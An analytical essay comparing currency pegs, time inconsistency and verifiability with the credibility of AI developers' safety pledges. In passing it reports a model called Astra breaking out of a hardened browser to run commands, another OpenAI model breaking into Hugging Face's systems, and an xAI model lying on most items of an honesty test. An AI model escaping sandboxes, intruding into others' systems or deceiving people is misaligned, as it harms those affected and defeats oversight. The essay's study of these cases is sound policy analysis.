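# Currency pegs, speculative attacks and the credibility of AI developers' safety pledges

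## Currency pegs, safety pledges and what is being compared

A currency peg is a government's public promise to keep its currency at a fixed price, or within a narrow band, against another currency. Hong Kong's monetary authority, for example, keeps the local dollar between 7.75 and 7.85 to the US dollar. Governments make such promises because a steady rate makes foreign trade and borrowing easier to plan. Some pegs last for decades, while others break within days under a speculative attack, which is heavy selling of a pegged currency by people who expect to profit if the peg breaks. Economists have spent about fifty years trying to explain the difference, and much of their answer depends on credibility, which is the probability that informed observers assign to a promise being kept.

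Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have also been making public promises that could become expensive to keep. A safety pledge is any published promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure, delay or restrict its models. These pledges are too new to be judged by a long record. The economics of pegs has a developed theory of when costly public promises survive. That theory is a reasonable source of tests for safety pledges, provided one checks at each step whether it still applies when the promise comes from a company rather than a central bank.

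### How a central bank holds a peg

A central bank holds a peg by standing ready to buy and sell its currency at the promised price. When people want to sell more of the currency than others want to buy, the bank buys the surplus with its reserves of foreign money.

An invented country pegs its crown at one US dollar and has reserves of $20 billion. Traders begin to doubt the peg and sell 5 billion crowns in a day. The central bank buys them all at the promised price, so the peg holds, but its reserves fall to $15 billion. The purchase also leaves 5 billion fewer crowns in private hands, so crowns become harder to borrow and interest rates rise. Three more days of such sales would use up the reserves.

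The bank can also raise interest rates directly, which makes it more expensive to bet against the peg. Suppose a trader borrows 100 million crowns for a month at 1% and changes them into $100 million. If the peg holds, she needs 101 million crowns to repay the loan and loses $1 million, ignoring any interest earned on the dollars. If the government devalues the crown by 10%, lowering the peg to 90 cents, those 101 million crowns cost her only $90.9 million, and she makes $9.1 million. The trade is worth making if she thinks the chance of devaluation is above roughly one in ten. To deter a trader who thinks the chance is one in two, the bank would need a rate of about 5.3% a month, or 85% a year with compounding.

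Investors demand more extra interest, at an annual rate, the sooner they expect a devaluation. A textbook published by Macmillan gives the example of investors who are sure of a 10% devaluation. If they expect it in a year, they want an extra 10% in interest. If they expect it within three months, the extra comes to about 46% at an annual rate, and within one month to more than 200%. Something similar happened in Sweden in September 1992, when it was defending the krona's link to the German mark. The overnight rate reached 75% and then, within a fortnight, 500%. High rates discourage investment and reduce output, so defending a peg this way hurts the whole country.

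Most defences are less dramatic. In late 2022, US interest rates rose well above Hong Kong's, and traders moved money out of the Hong Kong dollar. The peg survived, although the pool of cash in Hong Kong's interbank system fell by more than 90% from its 2021 peak, according to VoxChina's *How Credible Is Hong Kong's Currency Peg*.

A government cannot fix its exchange rate, let money cross its borders freely and set interest rates to suit the domestic economy all at once. Economists call this constraint the trilemma. Suppose everyone trusts the pound's peg to the mark, and Britain pays 6% interest while Germany pays 10%. Anyone holding pounds can earn four percentage points more by moving into marks, with no exchange risk. Investors therefore sell pounds until British rates rise to 10% or the Bank of England runs out of marks. A government that wants both the peg and its own interest rate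 has to stop money from crossing its borders freely, as many did in the decades after the Second World War.

Britain faced this constraint in 1992. The German central bank had raised rates to deal with the spending that followed reunification. Britain had a weak economy and wanted lower rates, but it had tied the pound to the mark. On 16 September the government raised its rate from 10% to 12%, announced a further rise to 15%, and then gave up the peg that same day.

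### What AI developers have promised

The most developed safety pledges are safety frameworks, standing documents in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what it will do if a model has them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, described its logic in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, the company will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place.

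A developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. It then runs evaluations to test how close a model is to that threshold. Most evaluations use tasks that are easier than causing real harm, so a model that fails them is probably well short of being dangerous. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer and acting once the threshold looks near. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks and lists the parts they share, including capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights (the files needed to run a copy), limits on how people can use the model, and conditions for halting its release.

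OpenAI went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. Its Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that much of that work was still paused and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being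 monitored.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had, among other things, broken out of a hardened web browser and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI announced the decision in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also judged that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on 3 September.

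So the pledge did stop work, and stopping was expensive. But not all of the delay was due to the pledge. After a different OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. The comparison with a currency peg is also weaker because OpenAI promised to involve outside testers but decided for itself both that Astra had crossed the line and that the safeguards were sufficient. A central bank in that position would be announcing the exchange rate as well as defending it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing to rewrite the framework at the time.

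The main pledges since 2023 are these:

- July and September 2023: the White House (2023) announces voluntary commitments from seven AI companies and then from eight more.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It promises to pause if it cannot put the required safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework.
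- May 2024: sixteen companies promise, around a summit in Seoul, to write frameworks of their own.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy and makes part of it depend on what competitors do. Anthropic revises the text four more times by July.
- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let a US government centre test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.
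- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding", as reported by Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Two ways to test a pledge

People who talk of rivals "testing" a safety pledge may mean inspection or competitive pressure. Inspection is checking whether the developer is keeping its pledge. Competitive pressure is action by rivals that gives the developer more to lose by keeping it.

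A safety pledge is harder to check than a currency peg. Anyone can see the exchange rate at any time, so the only uncertainty is whether the peg will hold under pressure. Safety pledges are easiest to check when the developer has published a number. Model Republic's newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes xAI's pledge not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, by the newsletter's account, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI responded that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Outsiders could dispute whether xAI had kept its pledge only because it had published a specific limit.

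Often there is no figure to check, or few people check it. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post, welcomed the Seoul promises but complained that almost nobody paid attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies were following them. Governments can check more closely, but the public may not learn how they do it. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the White House to publish the voluntary framework under which it reviews new models.

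Competitive pressure on a developer doesn't depend on anyone seeing its internal files. When a rival releases a better model, a cautious company loses more with each week it delays. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February gives this as the company's reason for no longer promising to meet its full safety standard regardless of what others do. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would "set the pace". It said this had not yet happened.

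A developer may pass every inspection while its pledge requires little sacrifice, but this is weak evidence that it will keep the pledge when doing so becomes hard. Similarly, a peg to the German mark can look solid while German interest rates are low. The problem is worse for AI pledges because traders test a peg every trading day, while an if-then pledge requires no major sacrifice until a model approaches the threshold.

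The currency trilemma has only a loose parallel among AI developers. In their version, a company cannot hold to a fixed safety standard, compete with rivals in an open market and choose its release dates on commercial grounds all at once. Anthropic's rewrite looks like a choice among these, since it loosened the standard and kept competing. But traders enforce the currency trilemma quickly, because they will move money for a small sure gain. A developer can have all three things if its safeguards are inexpensive or happen to be ready on time, so it has to choose only when safety work falls behind capability.

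### Matching the parts

The comparison is an original argument. The economists made no claims about AI, and no published work appears to compare safety pledges with pegs in full, though a few come close. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that the one making it will follow through. It mentions economic policy, along with treaties and contracts, as a setting where this matters, but does not develop the parallel. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) is a mathematical model of a race in which players can agree beforehand to play safe in every round. Players give up some of their payoff to join the agreement and are penalised if they break it. The agreement stands only if all players accept it, whereas a government can announce a peg alone.

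*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) contains something closer to an objection. Everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without having to keep it, and outsiders may be unable to tell who has followed through when the work is complex. It may therefore be better to ask how to judge a developer's trustworthiness apart from its formal commitments. This is a fair warning about a theory that assumes promises are as easy to check as an exchange rate.

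| Part | Currency peg | Safety pledge | Does the pairing hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promiser | A government and its central bank | An AI developer | Mostly |
| Target | A published exchange rate | A capability threshold and the safeguards tied to it | In doubt: the developer often judges its own compliance |
| Reserve | Foreign money | A lead over rivals, and the money and computing power to absorb delay | In doubt: nobody publishes the size of a lead, and rivals do not buy it |
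| Attacker | Speculators | Rival developers | In serious doubt: rivals may have no wish to break the pledge |
| Gain to the attacker | A profit if the peg breaks | Customers and investment won while the promiser waits | In serious doubt: the gain comes while the pledge holds |
| Cost of exit | Lost credibility | Lost trust among customers, staff and governments, and possibly legal trouble | Plausible, but of unknown size |

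The comparison is weakest on what the attacker gains. George Soros, whose fund sold pounds on a huge scale in 1992, called it "a one-way bet". He stood to lose a few days' interest if the peg held and to make a fortune if it broke. A rival AI company, by contrast, does best while the cautious developer keeps its word and stays paused, and loses that advantage when the developer gives in and releases its model. A rival may therefore be more like the German central bank, which raised interest rates for its own reasons and made Britain's promise painful to keep without betting against it. If so, safety pledges can come under severe pressure without ever suffering a speculative attack in the proper sense. Any part of the theory that depends on a speculator would then have to be applied to someone else, perhaps investors or customers who leave because they expect others to leave.

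The reserve is a more promising match, and Anthropic's policy comes close to describing one. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. A central bank that defended its currency until its reserves ran low would be doing much the same. But the central bank in the invented country above lost exactly $5 billion when 5 billion crowns were sold, whereas a lead shrinks with time and rivals' progress, and the company can only estimate how much is left.

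*Speculative attacks, Private Signals and Intertemporal Trade-offs* (Tarashev, 2008) describes an authority under attack that weighs the immediate relief of giving in against the credibility it would gain by resisting. A developer with a delayed model faces a similar choice about whether to keep its safety pledge. It may also have to consider lawmakers because, as GovAI notes, company frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

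## Why a promise made in good faith may later be broken

A government can announce a peg, mean it, and still find a year later that devaluing is the better choice, even though its aims have not changed. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. The standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and so announces that it will not build dams there. Once the houses are there, though, protecting them is worth the cost. People who understand this build on the plain anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

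The government in this story makes the best decision available each time, and it is neither dishonest nor short-sighted. But people choose where to live by guessing what it will decide later. By the time it decides, they have already chosen, so it no longer has any reason to consider how its decision affects where they build. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a law against building there would work better than a series of sensible decisions.

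### The temptation to surprise

In the monetary version, unions and employers agree on wages for the year ahead based on a guess about inflation. If prices then rise faster than they guessed, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls for a while. A devaluation has much the same effect in a small trading country, because it raises prices after wages are set. A peg is therefore partly a promise not to surprise workers with this kind of inflation.

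Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, wrote the government's loss in a given year as

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts. a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much the country gains from each point of surprise inflation. The government wants z to be as low as possible. Barro and Gordon assume that it shares the preferences of a typical citizen, so it has no private aim.

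Suppose that a is 0.5 and b is 2, with inflation in percentage points. If people expect no inflation, the first point costs 0.25 and brings a gain of 2. More inflation is worth having until a little more hurts as much as it helps, which happens at b/a, or 4%. The losses are then as follows, with a negative number meaning a gain:

| | Inflation turns out to be 0% | Inflation turns out to be 4% |
|---|---|---|
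| People expected 0% | 0 | −4 |
| People expected 4% | 8 | 4 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the government's loss is 4 lower if it chooses 4% inflation than if it chooses zero. Wage-setters can work this out, so they build 4% inflation into their contracts. Because the inflation is expected, it creates no extra jobs, and the government ends up with a loss of 4. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would be 0. Barro and Gordon call the gain from breaking a trusted promise the temptation. In general it equals b²/2a, which is 4 in this example.

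The government suffers the largest loss in the table, 8, when it keeps a promise that nobody believes. Wages have risen by 4% but prices have not, so labour is expensive and firms cut jobs. A peg that people doubt is therefore harder to hold than one they trust, even before any speculator attacks it.

The temptation also changes over time. Barro and Gordon expect b, the benefit of surprise inflation, to be high in recessions and wars, and when the government has large debts in its own currency, because surprise inflation reduces the real value of those debts. They calculated that with US public debt at around $1 trillion in 1981, one extra percentage point of inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. A government that makes a promise in a quiet year may therefore face a stronger temptation to break it later. Concern for its reputation can restrain a government, although in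 their model it is not enough to bring inflation down to zero.

Political pressure can also lead an institution to break a promise. In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank abandoned its commitment to stop the franc from rising above a set value against the euro. Money and Banking's *A Swiss lesson in time consistency* argued that inflation and growth had given the bank no reason to do so, and attributed the decision to political pressure. The bank's holdings of foreign currency had grown to more than 70% of Swiss annual output, and people worried about losses to taxpayers.

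### Borrowing a stricter country's credibility

If people don't believe a government's promises about inflation, it may do better to promise a fixed exchange rate with a country whose promises they do believe. Italy and several other high-inflation countries did this through the European Monetary System, which from 1979 kept members' currencies within bands against one another and in practice tied them to the German mark. Giavazzi and Pagano (1986), in *The Advantages of Tying One's Hands*, asked why such countries would accept this discipline. If Italian prices rise faster than German ones while the exchange rate stays fixed, Italian exporters lose business, so membership adds a penalty to inflation. The public knows this and so expects less inflation.

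The earlier example shows why a government might volunteer for this. Suppose the penalty adds 1.5 to the government's loss for every point of inflation. The government now stops at 1% inflation instead of 4%, and wage-setters expect 1%. Its loss falls from 4 to 1.75, even though that includes a penalty of 1.5, which it incurs every year. Giavazzi and Pagano found that membership always benefits governments that do not value the revenue from printing money. Whether other governments benefit depends on how much they value that revenue, how often the system lets them devalue, and how much lost competitiveness they can recover when they do.

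All this assumes that a peg is difficult to leave. A government that could drop it whenever it liked would still be tempted to break its promise. *Can the European Monetary System Be Copied Outside Europe?* (1988) concluded that it could not, because the European Community had other institutions that depended on stable exchange rates, which made its exchange rate targets more believable than they would have been elsewhere. The pain of leaving may also make a peg more believable. *Pegged exchange rate regimes* found that exits over two decades had often come with crises, and that the crises cost more the longer the peg had lasted.

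### What pegs have delivered

Arvai and Duque Gabriel (2024), in *Gains from Commitment*, tried to measure the benefits of pegging in 170 economies between 1950 and 2019. They identified 282 moves to a more fixed exchange rate, including entries into a currency union. Inflation averaged 4.8% under pegs and 11.9% under floating rates, but countries choose when to peg, and high inflation is one reason they do. So the researchers estimated how likely each country was to peg in a given year, using its recent inflation, growth, trade and government spending and a measure of its credibility. They then gave the most weight to pegs that looked unlikely. Spain's peg to the mark in 1994, which had mainly political motives, counts for more than Ukraine's peg to the dollar in 2000, which came during an economic crisis.

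Five years after the peg began, prices were 13.4% lower and output was about 4% higher than they would have been without it. The difference in prices amounts to about 2.2 points less inflation a year. A second method gave 2.4 points.

These are substantial gains, but they come from pegs that lasted. For a cleaner comparison, Arvai and Duque Gabriel left out countries that went back to a more flexible rate within about five years. Their figures therefore measure what a country gains by making the promise and keeping it, and are little help in estimating what a government can expect to gain on the day it makes the promise. In their model, the gains vanish if firms expect the peg to collapse, because firms then raise prices in advance. They estimate that if leaving cost Italy 5%, its peg would last about five years on average.

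They also found that less credible countries gained more. Each extra point on a 100-point credibility scale reduced the effect on prices by 1.18 percentage points. But they calculated each country's score as the level of credibility that would produce its actual inflation, so this may partly mean that countries with high inflation had further to fall. In Italy, their main example, inflation averaged 14.5% from 1972 to 1985, when its currency was floating, and 4.5% from 1986 to 1999, when it was pegged. German inflation also fell by more than half between those periods, from 4.6% to 2.1%, so the peg can hardly explain all of Italy's improvement.

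If weak governments gain most from a peg, they might also defend it hardest, although the usual models of currency crises imply the opposite. In those models, wage-setters expect a big devaluation from a central bank that does not much mind inflation, so they demand big pay rises, and holding the peg then causes heavy job losses. Tarashev and Zabai (2015), in *Intertemporal tradeoffs in exchange rate management*, added a second period. A central bank that holds its peg gets to join a currency union, after which it can no longer devalue. One that gives up the peg has to manage a floating currency while still tempted to inflate, and this is worst for the bank with the strongest temptation.

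The weaker bank holds the peg longer if the later benefit of holding it rises faster with the bank's weakness than the immediate harm does. In the model, this can happen if wage-setters trust the peg for as long as keeping it makes sense, or if long contracts fix enough wages in advance, since workers on those contracts cannot react to their doubts. The result is purely theoretical and depends on there being a currency union to join.

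### The temptation to release first

An AI developer faces a similar problem when one of its models reaches a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready. The people who wrote the company's safety pledge may have been sincere, but the delay was hypothetical then. Now the company has a finished model that customers would pay for, and a rival may be about to release its own. Here, b is the revenue and the lead that the company would gain by releasing now, and it is probably largest when rivals are close behind.

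Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models this as a race between two firms whose AI systems get better and safer the longer they work on them. Whoever releases first takes the larger share of the market, 70% in the main example. In that example, a firm with no rival would release after 2.4 units of time, and the best time for society, counting the harm from unsafe systems, is 2.64, but the two rivals release at 0.38. By the formulas in the example, each would earn more than twice as much if both waited until 2.4. But a firm that expects its rival to wait until then can release a moment earlier and take 70% of the market instead of half, earning 40% more revenue.

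If the firms can make only empty promises to wait, they ignore those promises and release at 0.38 as before. Public pledges can sustain a delay if others can see a breach and punishment follows, but visibility alone is not enough. Qi's proof assumes that a firm cannot release early once it has made a credible pledge, so the model shows how much credibility would be worth but not how a developer might gain it. Qi also reads Anthropic's 2026 retreat from its promise to pause as confirmation of the model. The retreat is consistent with the model, but Anthropic had made its promise alone, and in the model the pledges that succeed are made by both firms.

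*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* examines punishment in more detail. In its model, unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. If they work one and a half times as fast as safe developers and the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, developers would do better as a group by being safe. Unsafe behaviour spreads anyway, because developers copy whoever is doing well.

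A player who keeps the safety agreement can slow down a partner who breaks it, but doing so also slows the punisher. If punishing slows the punisher only a little and the cheat a lot, players who keep their word and punish cheats do well over much of the range where there is a conflict. If it slows both equally, some players survive by making the pledge and breaking it. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results, though weaker penalties deter less.

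It is hard to say what slowing down a rival would mean in practice. The paper suggests damaging the cheat's public reputation or using legal contracts. Its model also defines the common good narrowly, because it counts only the developers' gains and losses, not anyone else's. It therefore treats unsafe development as the best outcome overall when the chance of disaster is below 33%.

### Who acts on a safety pledge?

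In both AI models, the people who respond to a pledge are rivals who have made one too. Wage-setters, by contrast, act on the government's promise before the government has to keep it, and they reward a government they believe by accepting smaller pay rises. They also have good reason to forecast carefully, since a mistake comes out of their own pay. If nobody responds to a safety pledge in this way, it makes little difference to a developer whether its pledge is believed. The public would still bear the harm if the developer broke the pledge, but the developer would face no penalty in advance to discourage it from doing so.

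Recruits may act on a company's safety pledge by turning down other offers, and the company gains employees as a result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, emphasizes recruitment. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract talented people and push other companies to copy them. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of one of these practices, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

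The evidence for this is his own experience. He gives no figures, names no practice that a competitor adopted in this way, and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. It is plausible that scarce researchers have this kind of influence, but a recruit can see many responsible practices in operation when she accepts the job, whereas a promise to pause concerns an event that may be years away. By then the company has already benefited from her work. Kydland and Prescott's patent example is similar. Once an inventor has produced something useful, the government would serve the public better by refusing the patent it had offered as an incentive. Employees can at least leave, and the company may need them most just when it is tempted to release a model. A useful test would be whether Anthropic found it harder to hire or keep safety-minded staff after it weakened its pledge in February 2026.

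If rivals do copy good practices, the temptation itself would also shrink, because a developer gives up less by waiting when its competitors are waiting too. Amodei thinks the method works best for the company in the lead, but he accepts that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Customers seem less likely than recruits to hold a developer to its safety pledges. A business that builds its products on one company's model relies on that company and may care a lot about promises to protect its data. But it usually wants the next model, so it is less likely to insist on a promise to delay it. Much of the harm that safety pledges are meant to prevent would also fall on people other than the customer. A wage-setter who misjudges inflation takes a pay cut, but a customer who misjudges a developer's promise about biological weapons will probably notice nothing unless there is a catastrophe.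 Amodei claims only that customers "sometimes" have an effect like that of recruits.

Legislators are the closest counterpart to the wage-setters. If they expect developers to keep their pledges, they can leave the rules light, which benefits the developers greatly. If they expect the pledges to fail, they can legislate in advance, and the rules will also bind a company that would have kept its pledge. That company is in the position of a government that means to keep inflation at zero and faces 4% wage rises anyway. But wage-setters can correct a mistake in the next pay round, while a legislature may take years, and the model will have been released by then. GovAI noted that pledges have also served as a basis for laws, rather than simply replacing them.

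A law could also add a publicly known penalty for a developer that breaks its pledge, as the European Monetary System did for Italy. A pledge that depends on what competitors do, like part of Anthropic's current policy, works more like a peg to a country with high inflation, because it ties the developer to the standards of its least careful rival. Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. A company that doubts it can resist temptation would have good reason to want this, like Tarashev and Zabai's weak central bank. But so would a company that wanted its rivals to slow down, so asking for a law is little evidence of whether a developer would keep its pledges without one.

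## How clearly a target must be stated before anyone can check it

A penalty for breaking a promise deters nobody unless other people notice the breach. Italians could look up the lira's rate against the mark on any working day. If their government had instead promised to limit the growth of the money supply, they would have had to follow statistics that come out late and are hard to interpret. Some economists think the main merit of a peg is that people can easily see whether it is being kept.

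### Why a visible promise is easier to enforce

Most plans to bring down inflation have targeted the exchange rate, which is conventionally thought to impose more discipline than the alternatives. Canavan and Tommasi (1997), in *On the Credibility of Alternative Exchange-Rate Regimes*, noted that theory offered no clear reason for this, and proposed one. In their version of Barro and Gordon's model, people do not know how serious the government is about inflation, and they can monitor the exchange rate more easily than other possible targets. A serious government then prefers the more visible target, presumably because it wants people to know it is serious. In some circumstances it will fix the exchange rate even though this leaves it less able to respond to foreign shocks.

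A government with a floating currency controls inflation only loosely, so when prices jump, people cannot tell whether it planned the jump or had bad luck. It controls a pegged exchange rate much more exactly, so people know that a devaluation is deliberate. *Transparency, reputation, and credibility under floating and pegged exchange rates* (Herrendorf, 1999) shows that a country with a credibility problem can therefore get lower inflation from a peg than from floating, as long as the peg does not import too much foreign inflation or instability. The result holds even if the government faces no direct penalty for devaluing, because it is enough that people can see what the government did. Giavazzi and Pagano's earlier argument for joining the European Monetary System depended on an extra penalty for inflation.

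Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2007), in *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument*, explain why a noisy target leads to worse outcomes. In their model, people see the exchange rate exactly, but not the money growth the central bank intended. They see only inflation, which is the intended growth plus a random shock. To hold the bank to its target, they have to respond to high inflation in a way that hurts the bank, for instance by expecting more inflation in later years.

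With a peg, people neither punish an honest central bank nor let a cheating one escape, but with an inflation target they risk both mistakes. Suppose an honest bank aims for 0% inflation, a cheating bank aims for 4%, and shocks to inflation have a standard deviation of two percentage points. If people punish any inflation above 3%, they catch the cheating bank in 69% of years, but they also punish the honest bank in 7% of years because of bad luck. If they raise the limit to 5%, they almost never punish the honest bank, but the cheating bank escapes in 69% of years.

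Visibility matters in this model only when the central bank cannot bind itself to its promise. If it can, nobody needs to check on it, so it should choose what Atkeson and colleagues call the tightest instrument, the one most closely tied to inflation. Even when the bank cannot bind itself, they rank the exchange rate second to interest rates, which are just as visible and which the bank can make tighter by the way it sets them. They recommend the exchange rate mainly for countries whose financial markets work too poorly to use interest rates.

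### How many days it takes to confirm a peg

You can check a plain dollar peg just by comparing today's rate with yesterday's. Many governments have promised something more complicated. From 1992 Chile tied the peso to a basket (a weighted average of the dollar, the mark and the yen) and let it move up to 10% either side of the central rate. In *Verifying Exchange Rate Regimes*, Frankel, Fajnzylber and colleagues (2000) asked how much data an outsider would need to confirm that a central bank was following such a rule.

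They used daily exchange rate changes to estimate how closely the peso followed each currency in the basket. They counted a regime as verified if the data were consistent with the weights the government had announced and inconsistent with weights of zero, roughly what one would expect if the peso were not tied to any currency. The table shows the results for four periods in Chile.

| Period | Announced target | Band | Announced dollar weight | Estimate after 200 trading days | Verified? |
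|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–88 | Dollar | ±2% | 1.00 | 0.92 | Yes |
| 1988–89 | Dollar | ±3% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1989–91 | Dollar | ±5% | 1.00 | 0.90 | Only in part |
| 1992–94 | Dollar, mark and yen | ±10% | 0.50 | 1.04 | No |

In the last of these periods the peso moved almost one for one with the dollar, even though the basket also included the mark and the yen. Frankel and colleagues could not confirm Chile's basket in any later period they tested either. Israel's basket had five currencies, and they could clearly confirm it only from December 1991 to May 1995. To see whether their tests could tell a true rule from a false one, they took the periods that had passed and replaced the peso and the shekel with the Swiss franc, then with random numbers. The announced weights failed in most of these samples, as they should have.

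In simulations with a 2% band, an outsider needed fewer than 100 trading days to tell a basket from a random currency at least half the time. With a 10% band it took more than 500, or about two years. At that width, increasing the number of currencies in the basket from one to three added over 200 days. Frankel, Schmukler and Serven (2000), in *Verifiability and the Vanishing Intermediate Exchange Rate Regime*, pointed out that checking may take longer than the regime lasts. In three of the four basket periods in the Chilean data, the rules stayed the same for only 236 to 326 trading days.

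Anyone who knows the basket's weights can work out the band and see whether the peso is inside it. This check is easier than the statistical tests, which require evidence that the central bank is using the basket to manage the peso. But it proves little when the band is wide, because an unmanaged currency may stay within 10% of some central rate for months. It is also impossible when the weights are secret, as some governments have kept them.

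Frankel and colleagues argued that a government can hardly earn credibility from a rule if nobody can tell whether the government is following it. They did not claim that a peg lasts longer because it is easy to check.

### Numbers and adjectives

An AI developer that can rewrite its own safety framework is like a central bank that cannot bind itself, so by Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe's argument it should matter a good deal whether outsiders can see what the developer has promised. Some pledges, such as xAI's former 50% limit on lying, are nearly as plain as a dollar peg. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, records that xAI dropped the figure in June 2026. The new text refers to acceptance criteria for each risk, with a margin of security, which leaves outsiders no figure to compare with a test score.

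Other pledges are more like wide currency bands. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, once wrote that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) "will" lead it to update its safety case. A later version said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", which a developer could keep to without ever updating one.

Frankel and colleagues thought a peg with an escape clause would be even harder to verify, because the event that triggers the clause rarely happens. If-then pledges are hard to verify for the same reason, even when precisely worded.

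The case for vaguer wording is that a number can be a poor measure of danger. A score on an honesty test is easy to see but only loosely connected to catastrophe. Outsiders most want to know whether a developer has contained the risk of catastrophe, but they cannot observe that. Central banks face the same trade-off between an instrument the public can see and one closely linked to the outcome that matters. A developer that learns it chose a bad number should change it, and can do so without making the pledge harder to check. Anthropic used to promise a full assessment whenever a model showed a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements had built up. It now promises risk reports every three to six months, which anyone can check by date.

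If Canavan and Tommasi are right that serious governments prefer targets the public can easily check, a developer that means to keep its pledge has a reason to choose wording that outsiders can check. Vague wording is therefore some evidence that a developer doesn't mean to keep its pledge, but only if a precise alternative would have measured the danger about as well.

### Scoring the promises made to the White House

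Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple signed up to them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the wording of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for evidence in what each of the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. On the promise to protect model weights the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The body of one version of the paper gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and, as it also reports, nobody scored above 67%.)

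A low score does not show that a company broke its commitments. Wang and colleagues gave a point only where they found published evidence, yet just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A zero for security may mean that a company leaves its weights unprotected, or that it protects them well and does not describe how. Telling these apart would require checking what the company does, and public documents are not enough for that. Companies have good reason not to publish every detail of their defences, but they can safely disclose some information. Anthropic has disclosed that it has an insider risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft have described secure research environments.

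The method can also score companies too highly. The best-scoring commitment, on labelling and tracing AI-made sound and images, averaged 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. Meta's work with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Much of the trouble comes from how the commitments are worded. In one, companies "commit generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children, and it is unclear what would count as failing to do so. Two scorers working separately agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (76%) and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. By comparison, two people reading an exchange rate off a screen would agree every time. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the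 evidence that would show a company had met it.

### Changes that developers do not announce

Wang and colleagues scored companies against a fixed text. Safety frameworks change, so a reader also needs to know whether today's promise is the same as last year's. Zhu collected 43 files containing the frameworks of twelve developers, nine related documents, and everything the developers had published to explain their revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them.

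A commitment, for this purpose, is any statement in which the developer takes on a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". Zhu recorded whether the next version kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document, and also recorded new commitments. A change counts as material if it alters at least one of these:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold that triggers it
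- who has to act
- how strongly it binds
- what the developer will disclose
- what follows from a result

Changing "will" to "may" is a material change, but renumbering a section is not. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

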